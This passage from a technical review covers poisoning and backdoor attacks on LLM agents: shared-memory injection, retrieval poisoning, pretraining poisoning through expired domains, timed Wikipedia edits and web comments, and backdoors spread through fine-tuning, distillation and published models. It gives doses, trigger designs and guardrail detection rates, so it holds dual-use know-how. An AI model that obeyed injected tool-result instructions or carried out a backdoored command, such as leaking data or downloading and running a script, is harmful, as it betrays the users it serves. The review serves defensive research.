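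The attack depends on a memory shared between users. Dong and colleagues argue that this design is common because agents benefit from many people's experience. The memories in the experiments were unusually small. They began with four records or none, and other users asked only 30 or 50 questions while the attacker asked 10 or 15. On the hospital database, raising the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100 reduced the success rate from 68.9% to 31.1%. But the rate stayed above 80% on a second medical database and in the shopping test. It is therefore hard to predict how well the attack would work in a service with thousands of users.

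Nie and colleagues' retest did not include AgentPoison or MINJA. The published rates for these attacks come mainly from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3, and may not hold for current models.

### How memory prolongs an attack

A malicious web page normally affects an agent only while the page's text is in the agent's context. If the agent saves a claim from the page to its memory, it can retrieve the claim in later conversations, even after the user has closed the page or the site's owner has removed it. The configuration file that attackers overwrote in OpenClaw is an extreme case because OpenClaw loads that file every time it starts.

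Let *w* be the chance that the false claim enters memory, *p* the chance that it misleads the agent on any later relevant request, and *n* the number of such requests. If the later requests are independent, the chance of at least one failure is *w* times the formula for repeated attack attempts:

*w* · [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*]

With *w* = 20% and *p* = 5%, the chance is 1% for one later request and about 19% for 60. Real requests are not fully independent, because an agent that ignores a claim once may keep ignoring it. But the calculation shows why a low success rate on a single request is a poor guide to the risk from a stored record.

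The delay also makes the cause harder to find. Chu describes an agent that retrieves a document in a routine search. The document corrupts the agent's memory and changes its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session. Chu presents this as a production incident but cites no source, so it is better read as an illustration. Chu surveyed 116 papers and found only six on memory attacks that last across sessions, and no benchmark that tests them.

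### Filtering and agreement between sources

A filter can remove suspicious passages after the search, such as those with unusual retrieval scores. Dahal and Xiong found that with one planted passage in the context, a detector of this kind caught 59 of 60 attacks that would otherwise have produced the false answer. With five, it caught none. This is plausible, because a planted passage's score no longer stands out when all the other passages are planted too.

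The accuracy of other filters depends heavily on the material. In *Semantic Chameleon*, a detector based on unusual keywords did very well on a fact-checking dataset but was close to random on a collection of security questions. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag MINJA's questions. With a prompt written for the medical attack, it caught 261 of 270 malicious questions to the medical agent but none of the 225 to the other two agents. With a general prompt, it caught some malicious questions to every agent but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions about one hospital database.

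Another approach is to compare sources. RobustRAG has the model consider each passage separately and then combines the results, so one false passage should not outweigh several true ones. TrustRAG groups passages by their vectors, filters out suspicious groups and resolves conflicts among the remaining passages. Dahal and Xiong tested TrustRAG, KeywordAgg (a method adapted from RobustRAG) and a prompt that told the model to be careful with unreliable evidence. The table shows the results for 100 questions from the 2.7-million-text store, with one passage planted for each question.

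| Defence | Replies containing the false answer | Replies a judge model said endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 42 |
| KeywordAgg | 42 | 20 |
| TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |
| Warning prompt | 70 | 55 |

Which defence is best depends on the scoring method. A reply that mentions the false answer to reject it counts as a successful attack in the first column but not in the second. The warning prompt made results worse under both methods. In another test, TrustRAG appeared to prevent 20 attacks and cause 20 new ones. When the researchers read all 40 pairs of replies, they confirmed 16 of the prevented attacks but only 6 of the new ones.

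Agreement between sources also stops being useful once most of the sources are false. With five planted passages, the judge found that the model still endorsed the false answer on 57% of questions with KeywordAgg, compared with 3% with TrustRAG, counting only questions where the judge reached a clear verdict on both defences. Methods that examine passages separately can also fail because some questions require combining facts from several documents. Dahal and Xiong built an attack that exploits this, using a planted passage that produces the false answer only when the model combines it with a genuine one.

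TrustRAG's good results may not hold up against an attacker who adapts. In Nie and colleagues' tests, the CRCP attack still succeeded 68 to 79% of the time against TrustRAG, and 65 to 86% across all four defences they tried. The scoring problem just described may inflate these rates. In one test without a defence, GPT-4o's replies contained the attacker's answer 88.2% of the time and the correct answer 32.6% of the time. If both figures cover the same questions, at least a fifth of the replies contained both answers, and some of those may have rejected the false one.

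Filters also can't restore evidence that the search never returned. *RAGuard* (2026) combines a retrained retriever with a filter on the retrieved passages, but does not claim to stop an attacker who floods the store with irrelevant documents to push out useful ones.

### Provenance labels and limits on writing

A provenance label records where a passage came from, who wrote it and when. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list such labels among the defences for retrieval, along with approved sources, separate memories and checks that documents are up to date. A label lets a program treat sources differently, although it does not show that a passage is true. For example, the office assistant could accept spending limits only from pages that the finance department has signed.

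The program should enforce that rule itself. If it only adds the label to the model's context, the defence depends on the model giving the label enough weight, and models are poor at tracking where text came from. Labels are also easy to lose. When an agent summarises five documents in one memory, the program has to attach all five sources to the new record. Otherwise, a claim from an unknown website may later look like the agent's own knowledge.

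Restricting who can write to the store can stop these attacks earlier, since they all require some way to add a record. An office could require approval for changes to its policy archive and keep a history so that it can undo them. These controls take staff time, delay useful updates, and do not stop an insider or someone with a stolen account. They are also impractical for an agent that has to search the open web.

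The equivalent defense for memory is to give each user a separate store. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could still hijack an account, but an attacker using MINJA would then need access to each victim's account instead of any account on the service. With separate stores, agents can no longer learn from other users' experience. Separate stores also do not prevent a user's agent from saving a false claim it read on a web page. A developer could require the user to approve new memories, though people may approve them without much thought if the agent asks often.

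## Poisoning the web text a model is pretrained on

Before a model becomes an agent, its developer pretrains it to predict the next token on billions or trillions of words, mostly from the public web. An attacker who gets text into this corpus doesn't need it to rank highly in search results or wait for an agent to open a page, but the text must survive the developer's collection and filtering, change what the model learns, and keep its effect through the later training that turns the model into an agent. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately.

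### Expired domains and timed edits

Early research on data poisoning usually assumed that the attacker could change a training set, without explaining how. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described how an attacker could do this by buying expired web domains or by editing Wikipedia at the right moment.

The domain attack works on datasets that consist of links. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million captions and image addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. If the owner of a listed domain lets the registration lapse, anyone can buy the domain and serve a different image under the old caption. Carlini and colleagues studied ten such datasets and found that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each for $60 a year or less.

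The researchers bought six of the expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests, without serving any altered images. A malicious owner could have poisoned over 800 of the downloads they counted. In a local experiment, they replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's images, or 0.00025%, and trained an image classifier on the result. The classifier gave a chosen picture the wrong label they intended 60% of the time.

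The Wikipedia attack relies on timing. Developers usually train on official snapshots of the encyclopedia, which for the English version start on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot preserves whatever a page contained when the program copied it. The program works through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a given one:

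copying time ≈ start of this snapshot + (last copying time − start of last snapshot)

If the program reached an article five hours into the last snapshot, it will probably reach it about five hours into the next. Most of Carlini and colleagues' predictions of these times were correct to within about 30 minutes. They combined the errors with records of how long editors took to revert changes, and estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would enter the English snapshot. Their estimates for the other languages they studied ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits, and they note that limits on editing and bans on IP addresses would probably stop anyone from poisoning Wikipedia on that scale.

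Both attacks have partial remedies. A dataset's publisher can list a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. Six of the datasets now do this, but checking hashes also rules out images that have only been resized. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Wikipedia could delay each snapshot and apply corrections made in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of reverted edits caught from 50% to 90%.

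Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used the domain attack on two of the datasets and found none.

### Comments on other people's pages

These remedies don't cover Common Crawl, the archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in many pretraining corpora. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus. Common Crawl has no trusted original to check a page against and no editors to correct errors.

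Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied whether an attacker could poison pretraining data from the rest of the web by posting comments. They took 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl, replaced existing comments with their own text and ran the pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3.

| Step | Share that passes (%) |
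|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4 |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8 |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1 |

Each share applies to what passed the step before, so the chance that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in the corpus is their product:

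0.034 × 0.719 × 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments, so an attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that 23% of pages with comments had a form that required no account, so finding enough open forms should not be difficult.

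The estimate could still be too high. To avoid harming real sites, Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own copies of common website software. A live site's spam filter might remove many of the comments. They also tested only one set of corpus filters. Using GPT-4.1 to revise the comments over several rounds did not significantly improve their survival rate.

Advertising turned out to be an ineffective way to poison pretraining data. The researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in archived pages. Websites usually load advertisements after the page itself, often in a separate frame that a crawler's text extraction doesn't read.

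Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues did this with GPT-4o mini, strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, a trigger string in 6.7%, and a claim that one brand was better than another in 65.3%. Rewriting may stop many artificial triggers, but it's much less useful against a false statement in ordinary language.

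To test whether such comments affect a model, the researchers pretrained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one brand over a rival. When 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured brand in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary instruction training, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, a difference of fewer than two comparisons out of only 60.

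### A fixed number of documents instead of a fixed share

Until recently, researchers usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data. That made larger models look safer, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would need more poison to reach the same percentage.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, and the others received half or twice as much. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. A backdoored model should write normally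 until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish.

They measured the result with perplexity, which is high when the next token is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

The attack counted as successful only if text with a trigger scored at least 50 points higher than text without one. With 250 documents, the difference exceeded 200 by the end of training for every model size. The attack failed with 100 documents.

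The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The next table compares that total with the number of tokens an attacker would need if success required poisoning a fixed 0.1% of the corpus.

| Model | Training tokens | Documents at 0.1% | Documents that sufficed | Their share of tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | About 7,100 | 250 | 0.0035 |
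| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | About 155,000 | 250 | 0.00016 |

The larger model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text, but this did not protect it. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned text. Another possible reason is that clean text almost never contains an artificial trigger, so it provides almost no examples of the trigger followed by normal writing.

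In another experiment, they resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. The same pattern held when they poisoned fine-tuning data instead.

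The percentage of training data that is poisoned does matter for general damage to a model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) used much larger amounts of poison and found that perplexity on clean text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, rose roughly as a power of the poisoned share. An attacker who wants only a backdoor can use far less poison, so has a good chance of leaving the model's ordinary performance intact.

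Producing gibberish, though, is a simple and obvious behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the 250-document result does not show that an attacker could make a frontier model steal data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the further training a model gets before release.

### From poisoned web text to a command-line agent

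Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour and whether it survived later training. They built agents that turn a user's request into terminal commands. The attacker wanted the agent to generate a command that downloads a script from a fixed web address and runs it. The attacker can replace the script at that address at any time, and so can decide after the model's release what the attack will do.

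The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, in four stages:

1. They pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a corpus of filtered web text, with poisoned documents at random positions.
2. They fine-tuned it on about 144,000 examples of terminal commands, general answers and safe replies.
3. They trained it to prefer safe answers, using 9,369 pairs of replies.
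4. They used reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks, rewarding commands that gave the correct result.

The attacker poisoned only the pretraining data. They could add documents making up at most 0.1% of the corpus, and they knew nothing about the model's design, its later training or the chat template it would use.

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document. Demonstrating documents imitate the attack with conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command. The researchers wrapped these conversations in 32 public chat templates, none of which matched the finished agent's. Rule-stating documents use ordinary prose rather than conversation to state that the trigger calls for the command, for example in a note about a software change or an answer on a forum. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both kinds on thousands of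 technical topics and in many styles, so that the link between trigger and command was the main thing they had in common.

The triggers also came in two kinds. The rare trigger was a run of punctuation that ordinary text does not contain. The ordinary trigger was any file path that included a certain company's name, and such paths might well appear on that company's computers.

### Results with 0.1% poison

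The researchers sampled 32 replies from the agent for each of about 1,000 test requests per trigger. The table shows the results after all four stages for models trained on rule-stating documents. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Model | Trigger | Requests with the command in at least one of 32 replies (%) | Single replies with the command (%) |
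|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Ordinary | 13.1 (0.5–30.6) | 0.7 (0.0–1.7) |
| 1.7 billion | Ordinary | 51.9 (24.4–83.5) | 10.9 (1.5–25.7) |
| 4 billion | Ordinary | 92.7 (87.9–96.7) | 50.9 (37.2–61.8) |
| 0.6 billion | Rare | 2.1 (0.0–3.6) | 0.1 (0.0–0.2) |
| 1.7 billion | Rare | 4.0 (0.3–9.4) | 0.4 (0.0–1.1) |
| 4 billion | Rare | 10.5 (3.8–20.0) | 1.8 (0.2–4.0) |

A reply counted as a success if it contained the download-and-run command with the attacker's address. The researchers did not run the commands. Instead, they had a judge model check a sample, which found that 98.5% of the commands produced with the ordinary trigger and 93.7% of those produced with the rare one would work as written. Models trained without poison never produced the command.

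Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate with the ordinary trigger was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues attribute the early rise to the fact that a newly pretrained model has not yet learned the agent's chat format. A developer who tested only the newly pretrained model could therefore miss the backdoor, especially as one of the three runs scored just 1.3% at that stage.

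Rule-stating documents worked far better than demonstrations, which achieved only 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a way of replying, which clean conversations later overwrite, while rule-stating documents teach something more like a fact. Clean training on terminal use never contradicts that fact. This explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of poison also differed in variety, since the rule-stating documents came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in 20.

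The average success rate of the rule-stating poison rose with model size for both triggers. The increase is much clearer for the ordinary trigger, because the three runs at each size varied so much for the rare one that the ranges for different sizes overlap. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend after instruction training, when the preference for a brand faded more in their larger models. This may be because their poison repeated 40 short passages for each pair of brands, whereas Hu and colleagues used widely varied documents and a specific trigger. We can't safely generalize either result to all pretraining poison.

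Ordinary tests did not reveal the attack. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, and the clean model 58.3%. After reinforcement learning, the models trained on rule-stating poison chose the right program for a terminal task 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. Their commands were identical to the reference command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean model. The fully trained agents never produced the malicious command on 300 terminal requests without a trigger, and did so in at most 0.06% of replies to trigger-free versions of the rare-trigger requests.

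### What 32 tries do to the success rate

An attacker may need only one success. By the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, a small chance per try grows as follows over 32 independent tries:

| Chance per try (%) | Chance over 32 tries (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 27.5 |
| 5 | 80.6 |

With the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command in 1.8% of replies. By this formula, it should have produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 44% of requests, but the measured figure is 10.5%. This is probably because some requests are more likely than others to produce the command. Suppose 10% of requests have an 18% chance of producing it on each try and the rest have none. The average is still 1.8% per try, but only about 10% of requests produce the command within 32 tries.

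The figure for 32 tries therefore estimates how many requests are vulnerable at all. The figure for single replies better estimates how often an attack would happen. If agents answered 1,000 different requests like those in the test once each, and every request contained the trigger, we would expect about 18 malicious commands with the rare trigger and 509 with the ordinary one.

### Triggers that the victim supplies

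An attacker who uses a rare trigger must first get the poison into the training data, perhaps years before the attack, and then get the trigger into something the agent reads, such as a web page or a support ticket. The second step is a form of prompt injection, and a defence that removes strange characters from incoming text could stop it.

An attacker doesn't have to deliver the trigger if it already appears in the agent's ordinary work. If the trigger is a company's name in a file path, for example, the company's own staff supply it whenever they ask the agent to work on such a file. The attacker needs no access to the company's computers and doesn't have to get anything past its filters. The company also can't remove the trigger from its agents' input without making them much less useful.

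After fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command for 92.0% of requests with new paths and 92.2% of those with paths from its training data, so the agent had not simply memorised the paths in the poisoned documents.

However, Hu and colleagues tested the two triggers with different kinds of requests, which probably explains some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%. They put the ordinary trigger into requests to set up software, and in their published example the user asks the agent to use a remote setup script. Downloading a script is a natural response to such a request. For the rare trigger, they used unrelated tasks, such as checking files, and excluded any that involved downloading or installing something.

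They also don't report testing the same setup requests with another company's name in the path, which would show how closely the backdoor depends on the name. If the agent also produced the command for many other companies, the attack would do more damage but be easier to discover.

An ordinary trigger also gives the attacker less control over when the backdoor activates. It could activate the first time a developer or customer tests the agent on an affected computer, and a download from an unknown address might reveal it.

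### Smaller amounts of poison

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a corpus of 100 billion tokens contains 100 million tokens of poison. Hu and colleagues' rule-stating documents averaged about 200 tokens, so this is roughly 500,000 documents, far more than Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model with less poison, using rule-stating documents and the rare trigger.

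| Poisoning rate (%) | Poisoned tokens | Documents | Success over 32 tries (%) | Success per try (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 million | About 500,000 | 20.0 | 3.96 |
| 0.01 | 10 million | 50,000 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 0.0005 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 1.4 | 0.07 |

Each row comes from one training run, and the run at 0.1% was the most successful of the three in the main experiment. At 0.0005%, the agent produced the command for 14 of 1,000 requests, in about 22 of 32,000 replies. It never did so for the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor was probably real. But this dose did slightly better than one 20 times as large, so one run per dose is weak evidence of the dose's effect.

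Another single run supports the same conclusion. Hu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a smaller corpus with 50,000 poisoned documents, and the rare trigger succeeded for 20.8% of requests. That rate was higher than in any of the three main runs at this size, even though those used ten times as many poisoned documents.

The attack never succeeded in five further runs with 250 documents. The 250-document result for gibberish did not carry over to this attack, but the two experiments are hard to compare because Souly and colleagues' documents were about eight times as long. Their 250 documents contained nearly as much text as 2,500 of Hu and colleagues'. The harmful command may also be harder to learn than gibberish, or the later training may have removed a weak backdoor.

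The estimate for web comments has the same problem. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, and nobody has shown that 250 such comments can create a backdoor. If an attacker needed 500,000 documents, and comments survived at the rate Graf and colleagues measured, the attacker would have to comment on over 12 million pages. The attacker could publish pages on their own websites instead, though neither study measured how many of those would enter a corpus.

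With the ordinary trigger, Hu and colleagues' attack on the 4-billion-parameter model failed with 250 poisoned documents and succeeded for 92.7% of requests with about 500,000. They report no runs in between, so the minimum number of documents for their most effective attack could lie anywhere in this range.

### Why the results may not hold for frontier models

The attack grew stronger with model size, so Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested. This trend is a reason for concern, but three sizes, the largest less than seven times the smallest, are weak evidence about models orders of magnitude larger.

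If an attacker had to poison a fixed 0.1% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, that would take 10 billion tokens, or about 50 million documents of the length they used. A fixed number of 500,000 documents would be only 0.001% of the corpus and far easier to supply. No experiment on agents has shown whether the share or the number of documents needed stays constant.

After the main pretraining, many developers add a stage called midtraining that gives more weight to high-quality text. Hu and colleagues did not include this stage. Midtraining might weaken a backdoor, as further clean training did in Souly and colleagues' language-switching test, or it might have little effect, as clean fine-tuning of the agents did.

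The malicious command was also a fixed string, so the experiment does not show that poisoned pretraining data could make an agent adapt an attack to the computer it finds, or hide a subtle flaw in the code it writes. The researchers inserted their documents directly into a corpus that others had already filtered, so they did not test whether an attacker's documents would get past those filters.

### Filtering and provenance

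A filter can remove suspicious documents before training, but it would have to find almost all the poisoned ones to prevent the attack completely. If a filter caught 99% of 500,000 poisoned documents, 5,000 would remain, twice as many as in the run at 0.0005%. Incomplete filtering could still help a lot. In the single runs, cutting the poison by 90% reduced the success rate from 20.0% to 0.8%.

Filtering also removes some clean text. If the same filter wrongly removed 1% of the clean documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the developer would lose about a billion clean tokens while removing 99 million poisoned ones. That loss may be acceptable for a large corpus, but much less so for a language with little text online. Graf and colleagues note that poison can also make up a greater share of the text in such a language.

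Demonstrating documents are easier to find than rule-stating ones, because conversations between a user and an assistant have recognisable markers. Hu and colleagues argue that rule-stating documents give a filter little to detect, especially when the trigger is ordinary. But they did not test any filters, and every document in their attack has to contain the attacker's address. A filter could search for download commands that repeat the same unfamiliar address across many unrelated pages. This would be much more likely to work with 500,000 documents than with 2,500.

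Rewriting the corpus might also help if it removed the address or changed the trigger. Graf and colleagues' results suggest that rewriting would often destroy a rare trigger. Nobody has tested it on rule-stating documents, which resemble the ordinary prose that survived rewriting best.

Developers can treat text differently according to where it came from, without having to recognise an attack. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers separate comments from the main text of a page, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare successive crawls to find newly added comments. Website owners could require accounts or limit how fast people can post. In Graf and colleagues' count, the website software WordPress runs on 85% of the pages with comments, so changing its default settings could protect many sites at once. These measures would not stop an attacker who publishes poisoned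 text on their own website.

Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a piece of information only if it appears on many independent sites. This would make poisoning harder, but it would also remove true information that only one site reports, and an attacker with enough domains could still make a false claim appear to have independent support.

Records of where each document came from would still help after an attack. If someone found the malicious address in an agent's output, the developer could trace the poisoned documents, find other text from the same sources and identify every model trained on them. Those models would need retraining or some other repair. For agents already in use, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check each command before it runs, because the attack has to produce a malicious command whatever the trigger.

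## Poisoning fine-tuning data, agent recordings and shared components

Developers turn a pretrained model into an agent by training it further on examples of tool use. They may write these examples, buy them or record another agent at work, and many start from a model someone else published. This training needs far less data than pretraining, often thousands of examples instead of billions of words. Each example also shows the model which tool call to make, so an attacker can teach a harmful call much more directly than through web text.

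| What the developer takes from others | Who could tamper with it | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning examples | A data vendor, or a contributor to a public dataset | Some of the examples |
| Pages and tools that an agent uses while the developer records it | The owner of a website or tool | Text on the page or in the tool's results |
| A published model | Whoever trained or modified it | All of its training, but nothing after release |
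| An add-on that contains its own model | The add-on's publisher | The add-on, but not the agent's main model |

### Early backdoors

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write vulnerable code when a particular year appeared in the prompt and secure code otherwise. Later alignment training did not remove this behaviour. The model produced only text, so the harm depended on someone using the code.

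*BadAgent* (2024), by Wang and colleagues, applied the idea to tools. They fine-tuned agents on poisoned recordings so that a trigger in the user's request, or in something the agent read while working, caused a malicious action. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues report that a small share of poisoned data was enough to create a backdoor, and that the backdoor could survive fine-tuning on clean data. They also note that early work of this kind mostly involved short tasks and models without long reasoning.

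### A hundred poisoned examples

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested attacks delivered through fine-tuning examples, the environments where agents are recorded, and published models. They used the benchmarks τ-Bench, where an agent serves customers with tools, and WebArena, where it works on imitation websites. The attacker wanted the agent to send private information to an outside server when a trigger appeared.

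In the simplest attack, a dishonest data provider adds poisoned examples to the training set. With 4,000 clean examples from τ-Bench, adding 40 poisoned ones had no effect, adding 80 gave a success rate of 1.0%, and adding 100 gave 97.1%. Chance in training may explain part of this jump, so 100 is best read as a rough order of magnitude. On WebArena, with about 45,000 clean examples, the attack needed 225 poisoned ones to succeed at all and reached 99.1% with 454.

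The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data, so a performance test would not have revealed the backdoor. Larger models were no safer. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and 99.7% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

A trigger that looked like ordinary accessibility text, which describes a page for screen readers, also worked far better than a random-looking string. With 5% of the data poisoned and triggers of about 100 tokens, the success rate was 98.2% for the accessibility-style trigger and 8.4% for the random-looking one. An attacker can therefore use a trigger that both blends in and is easy for the model to learn.

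The results also depended on which harmful action the attacker chose. When the attacker wanted the agent to visit a malicious website instead of leaking data, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. A leak is easier to overlook because the agent can send the data and then finish the user's task.

### How an injection becomes training data

Recording people at work is expensive, so many developers record a strong "teacher" model and train a cheaper "student" on the result. This gives an attacker a way into the training data without any access to the dataset. Suppose a developer wants a small model for the office assistant, and the attacker runs the currency converter that the teacher will use:

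1. The attacker adds an instruction to the converter's results, telling the agent to send the user's details to an outside address.
2. The developer has the teacher work through practice expense claims. The teacher calls the converter and reads the instruction.
3. On some claims, the teacher obeys. It sends the details and then finishes the claim correctly.
4. The developer's software records what the teacher read at each step and what it did next.
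5. A filter keeps the recordings in which the teacher completed its task, including the poisoned ones.
6. The developer fine-tunes the student to reproduce the recorded actions.
7. The office installs the student. When the student reads the converter's result, it sends a real employee's details to the attacker.

Until the developer starts training, this is an ordinary prompt injection, and it may expose only invented data. Fine-tuning then turns a mistake that the teacher made some of the time into behaviour that the student learns as correct. The usual training objective is

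minimise −Σₜ log *p*(*a*ₜ | *o*ₜ)

where *o*ₜ is what the teacher had read at step *t* and *a*ₜ is what it did. The objective treats every recorded action as the right one. If *o*ₜ contains the injection and *a*ₜ is the leak, training makes the leak more likely whenever similar text appears.

Boisvert and colleagues carried out this attack on both benchmarks. For WebArena, the poisoned recordings had to get past two further models, one that described the goal of each recording and one that judged whether the actions made sense for that goal.

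| Result | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Student model | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Poisoned training samples | 200 of 4,000 (5%) | 1,242 of about 54,000 (2.3%) |
| Attack success before fine-tuning (%) | 17 | 41 |
| Attack success after fine-tuning (%) | 100 | 91.7 |
| Tasks completed before fine-tuning (%) | 22.6 | 0.6 |
| Tasks completed after fine-tuning (%) | 43.8 | 16.3 |

The students were already somewhat vulnerable to the injection before fine-tuning, so the fairest measure of the poison's effect is the increase of 83 percentage points on τ-Bench and 51 on WebArena. Even this may overstate the effect, because fine-tuning on clean recordings could also make a student more inclined to act on what tools return. A student fine-tuned on clean recordings would be a better baseline than one with no fine-tuning.

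The trigger in these tests was the whole injection. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can make a student much more likely to obey a particular injection, but it does not show that a harmless-looking phrase from the same page would trigger the same behaviour on its own. A filter could still detect the injection while the agent is working.

The poisoning rates are shares of training samples, not of websites or tools, so they do not show how many pages an attacker would need to control to poison 2.3% of a real developer's recordings. The attacker also needs the trained agent to return to the same page or tool, or to encounter the same text elsewhere.

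### What the safeguards missed

Boisvert and colleagues ran four guardrail models over the recordings to test whether a developer could have removed the poisoned samples before training. "Caught" is the share of poisoned samples that each guardrail flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of clean samples it flagged.

| Guardrail | WebArena: caught (%) | WebArena: false alarms (%) | τ-Bench: caught (%) | τ-Bench: false alarms (%) |
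|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AprielGuard | 69.3 | 0.0 | 9.7 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6 | 6.0 | 20.8 | 50.3 |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean τ-Bench samples because customer-service conversations contain addresses and card details. The presence of this personal data is little indication of whether an agent is leaking it or using it properly.

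AprielGuard did much better on WebArena, catching over two thirds of the poisoned samples with no false alarms. Its detection rate implies that it missed about 380. Boisvert and colleagues argue that these would still be enough to plant a backdoor, because 225 had some effect when they poisoned the data directly. But that attack used a different trigger and only began to work at 225 samples. They did not report training a student model on the filtered recordings, so how much AprielGuard would have helped remains uncertain.

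Two guardrails that monitored the finished agent did little to stop attacks. LlamaFirewall reduced attack success on WebArena from 91.7% to 84.6%, and Granite Guardian did not reduce it. Neither affected attack success on τ-Bench.

Further training did not help either. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a τ-Bench model they had poisoned directly on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it only for completing them. Task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success stayed at about 99.7%. None of these tasks contained the trigger, so training produced no leaks to penalise. Training that includes triggers and penalises leaks might work better, but a developer would have to know or guess the trigger.

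### Published models with a backdoor

Someone who publishes a model can poison as much of its training data as they like. Boisvert and colleagues simulated this by training models on data that was 50% poisoned for τ-Bench and 25% poisoned for WebArena, then fine-tuning them on clean data as an unsuspecting developer would. The attack success rate stayed above 90% on τ-Bench after thousands of clean examples. It stayed at 100% on WebArena, even though the clean data was the original training set without the poisoned samples.

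Syros and colleagues built a more demanding version for coding agents that reason before they act, using two open models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. When the trigger appeared in a file or file name, the model had to produce a well-formed tool call that would delete the user's workspace, leak every later terminal command or open remote access to the computer. The harness, the program that runs the agent's loop, executes such a call as it would a legitimate one.

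The researchers started with about 2,400 recordings of solved coding tasks. In some copies, they put the trigger into a tool result and added the malicious call to the model's next turn, along with reasoning in which the model acknowledged the trigger. Each poisoned recording had a matching copy without the trigger, in which the model continued its work. These pairs taught the model to react to the trigger rather than to something else in the file.

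They tested two poisoning rates, 25% and 50%, measured against the number of clean recordings. The matching copies make the actual share of poison smaller. At the higher rate it is

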